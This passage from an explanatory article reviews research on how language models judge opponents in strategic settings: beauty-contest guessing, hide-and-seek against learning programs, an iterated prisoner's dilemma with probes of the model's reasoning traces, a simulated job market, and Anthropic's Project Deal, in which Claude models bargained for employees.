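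These models guessed without observing their opponents' actions, so their guesses reflect only prior expectations. Those expectations were quite accurate for human opponents. The students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment guessed 29 on average when they played one another. In a large group with that average, the winning guess would be about 19, and most of the newer models guessed around 20.

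The models' expectations of other AI models were less accurate. According to Kim's published averages, if all 28 models had played one another, the average guess would have been 8.6 and the target 5.8. Claude Sonnet 4.5's typical guess of 9 would have been closer to the target than GPT-5's guess of 0. Like the students, the models that guessed 0 overestimated how far AI opponents would reason. A group of only the latest models would probably guess closer to 0.

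### Winning without understanding the opponent

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested whether a model that beats an opponent can also identify what kind of opponent it played. The test used 50-round matches of hide-and-seek, a version of matching pennies in which the seeker wins a point from the hider if their actions match and loses one if they differ.

The opponents were programs that learn as they play. The simplest learns how often the language model chooses each action. A deeper one treats the language model as a learner and predicts what it will have learned, and the deepest adds one more level of this reasoning. Because the opponents are programs, the researchers knew exactly how likely each was to choose each action in the next round, and what it believed the language model would do. They could therefore separately measure how well the language model won points,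 predicted the opponent's next action, and estimated the opponent's beliefs.

Training the model Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good choices against the deepest opponent raised its score against that opponent from −13.5 to +2.3 points per match as seeker, and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. A version that also learned to write out its reasoning improved in both roles too.

But that version was poor at predicting its opponent's actions and beliefs. Xie and colleagues measured the squared error of its predictions. For example, if the opponent has a 70% chance of choosing an action and the model predicts 50%, the error is 0.2², or 0.04. The trained model's average error for the opponent's next action was 0.131, while always answering "50%" would have given 0.052. The model's estimates of the opponent's beliefs were also worse than a constant answer. The test used only six matches and a different format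 from live play, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Good results against one opponent also didn't carry over to others. Another trained model won more than 33 points per match in both roles against a program that repeats an action after a win and switches after a loss, because that simple program was easy to exploit. The model roughly broke even against the deepest learner, and it lost 8.6 points as seeker and 17.5 as hider against GPT-5.4.

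GPT-5.4 was better at using information about an opponent than at inferring it. In 54 decisions, it chose the best action 66.7% of the time when given only the history, and 96.3% of the time when the researchers also told it what the opponent believed. When it estimated that belief itself, its average error was 0.027, about twice that of always answering "50%". Asking it to think about the opponent's beliefs before predicting an action didn't reliably improve its predictions.

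### Reading an opponent's strategy from its moves

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who misjudges a cooperative opponent can lose many rounds of cooperation. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examines how a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, identifies its opponents. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five opponents: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that chooses at random, one that plays tit for tat and one that plays grim trigger. It was shown only the last ten rounds and wasn't told when the game would end.

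Before each move, the model wrote out its reasoning. After every sentence, the researchers measured how likely the model would be to name each type of opponent, and to defect, if it had to answer at that point. The model usually formed a belief about the opponent before it decided on a move. In one round against an opponent that always cooperates, the model became confident of the opponent's type about halfway through its reasoning and decided to defect within five more sentences.

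In another game against the same kind of opponent, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected in the remaining 23. Defecting was the most profitable response because the opponent never retaliated. But tit for tat and grim trigger would also have cooperated in the first seven rounds, so the model could identify the opponent's strategy only after defecting.

The model had more trouble with tit for tat, which it misidentified in almost half of the rounds. In 94.6% of these cases, it had considered the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. The model's own moves contributed to some of the errors. After it defects, tit for tat defects too, and if both players keep defecting, the ten rounds the model can see soon look the same as a game against an opponent that always defects. The model then has good reason to keep defecting and never learns that the other player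 would have cooperated.

Against the random opponent, the model gave the right answer only 26% of the time, but on average it put an 87% probability on the best move. Defecting is the best response to any opponent whose moves don't depend on the player's, so the model could choose the best move without identifying its opponent. As with hide-and-seek, an evaluator who looked only at the model's choices would have overestimated its understanding.

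The model was inferring a strategy, which is different from inferring ability. It exploited an opponent that always cooperates, but this doesn't show that it judged the opponent to be weak.

### Judging rivals by who wins the work

Rivals in a market often can't see one another's actions and have to learn from the results. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a simulated labour market called AI-Work. In each round, a language model either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. It can see who won earlier jobs and every rival's public reputation, which is based on past performance, but not the rivals' true skills or how much they bid.

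The simulated clients prefer workers with good reputations and low prices. If q is a worker's reputation, from 0 to 1, and x is their bid as a share of the client's budget, the client's score for the worker is

U = q^0.6 / x^0.4

plus some random variation. A model can use this to learn about a rival. Suppose it has a reputation of 0.8 and bids 80% of the budget, but the job goes to a rival with a reputation of 0.6. Without random variation, and if both wanted the job and had time for it, the rival must have bid less than 52% of the budget. The loss therefore reveals a low price and says little about the rival's skill.

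Price mattered in the results. Among eight language models, GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share of the market, 15.0%, with an average winning bid of 55% of the budget. GPT-5 came second with 14.2% and an average winning bid of 74%. An observer who counted only the jobs each model won could overestimate the skill of a model that won by bidding low.

Chiu and colleagues found that models earned more when they considered rivals and market conditions in their written reasoning. The researchers also tested this directly by prompting some agents to consider both. These agents averaged 14.0% of the market, compared with 11.0% for agents without the instructions. This shows that thinking about rivals helps, but not that the models judged them correctly. The researchers scored how well the agents reasoned about their rivals in writing, but didn't compare the agents' conclusions with the rivals' hidden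 skills.

### Do people notice when their own agent is weaker?

Someone who sends an AI to bargain for them has to judge its ability from the deals it brings back. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people can do this. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude models buy and sell belongings for them. Anthropic ran the same market four times. In two runs, each person had an equal chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, or by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants didn't know which model they had.

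People represented by Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus sold for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought for $2.45 less, and the median price was $12. In one case Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

Participants hardly seemed to notice the difference between Opus and Haiku. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

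With only 28 people, though, the comparison could have missed a real preference. At least 20 of them would have had to prefer the results from Opus, the stronger model, for the difference to be statistically significant. Even if 65% of all such users preferred Opus's results, that would happen less than a third of the time in an experiment of this size.

The survey also asked people how satisfied they were, not which agent had bargained better. Someone who got a snowboard they wanted might be happy even if they had paid a few dollars too much. Participants saw the results of all four runs before ranking them, so they could compare what they had bought and sold. But a difference of $2 or $3 on an item is easy to overlook among many deals.

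A tough bargaining style would also have been a poor guide to which model an opponent was. Some participants told their agents to negotiate aggressively, but this had no significant effect on how much they sold or what they paid. The instruction also had no significant effect on their selling prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices that aggressive sellers had asked for to begin with.
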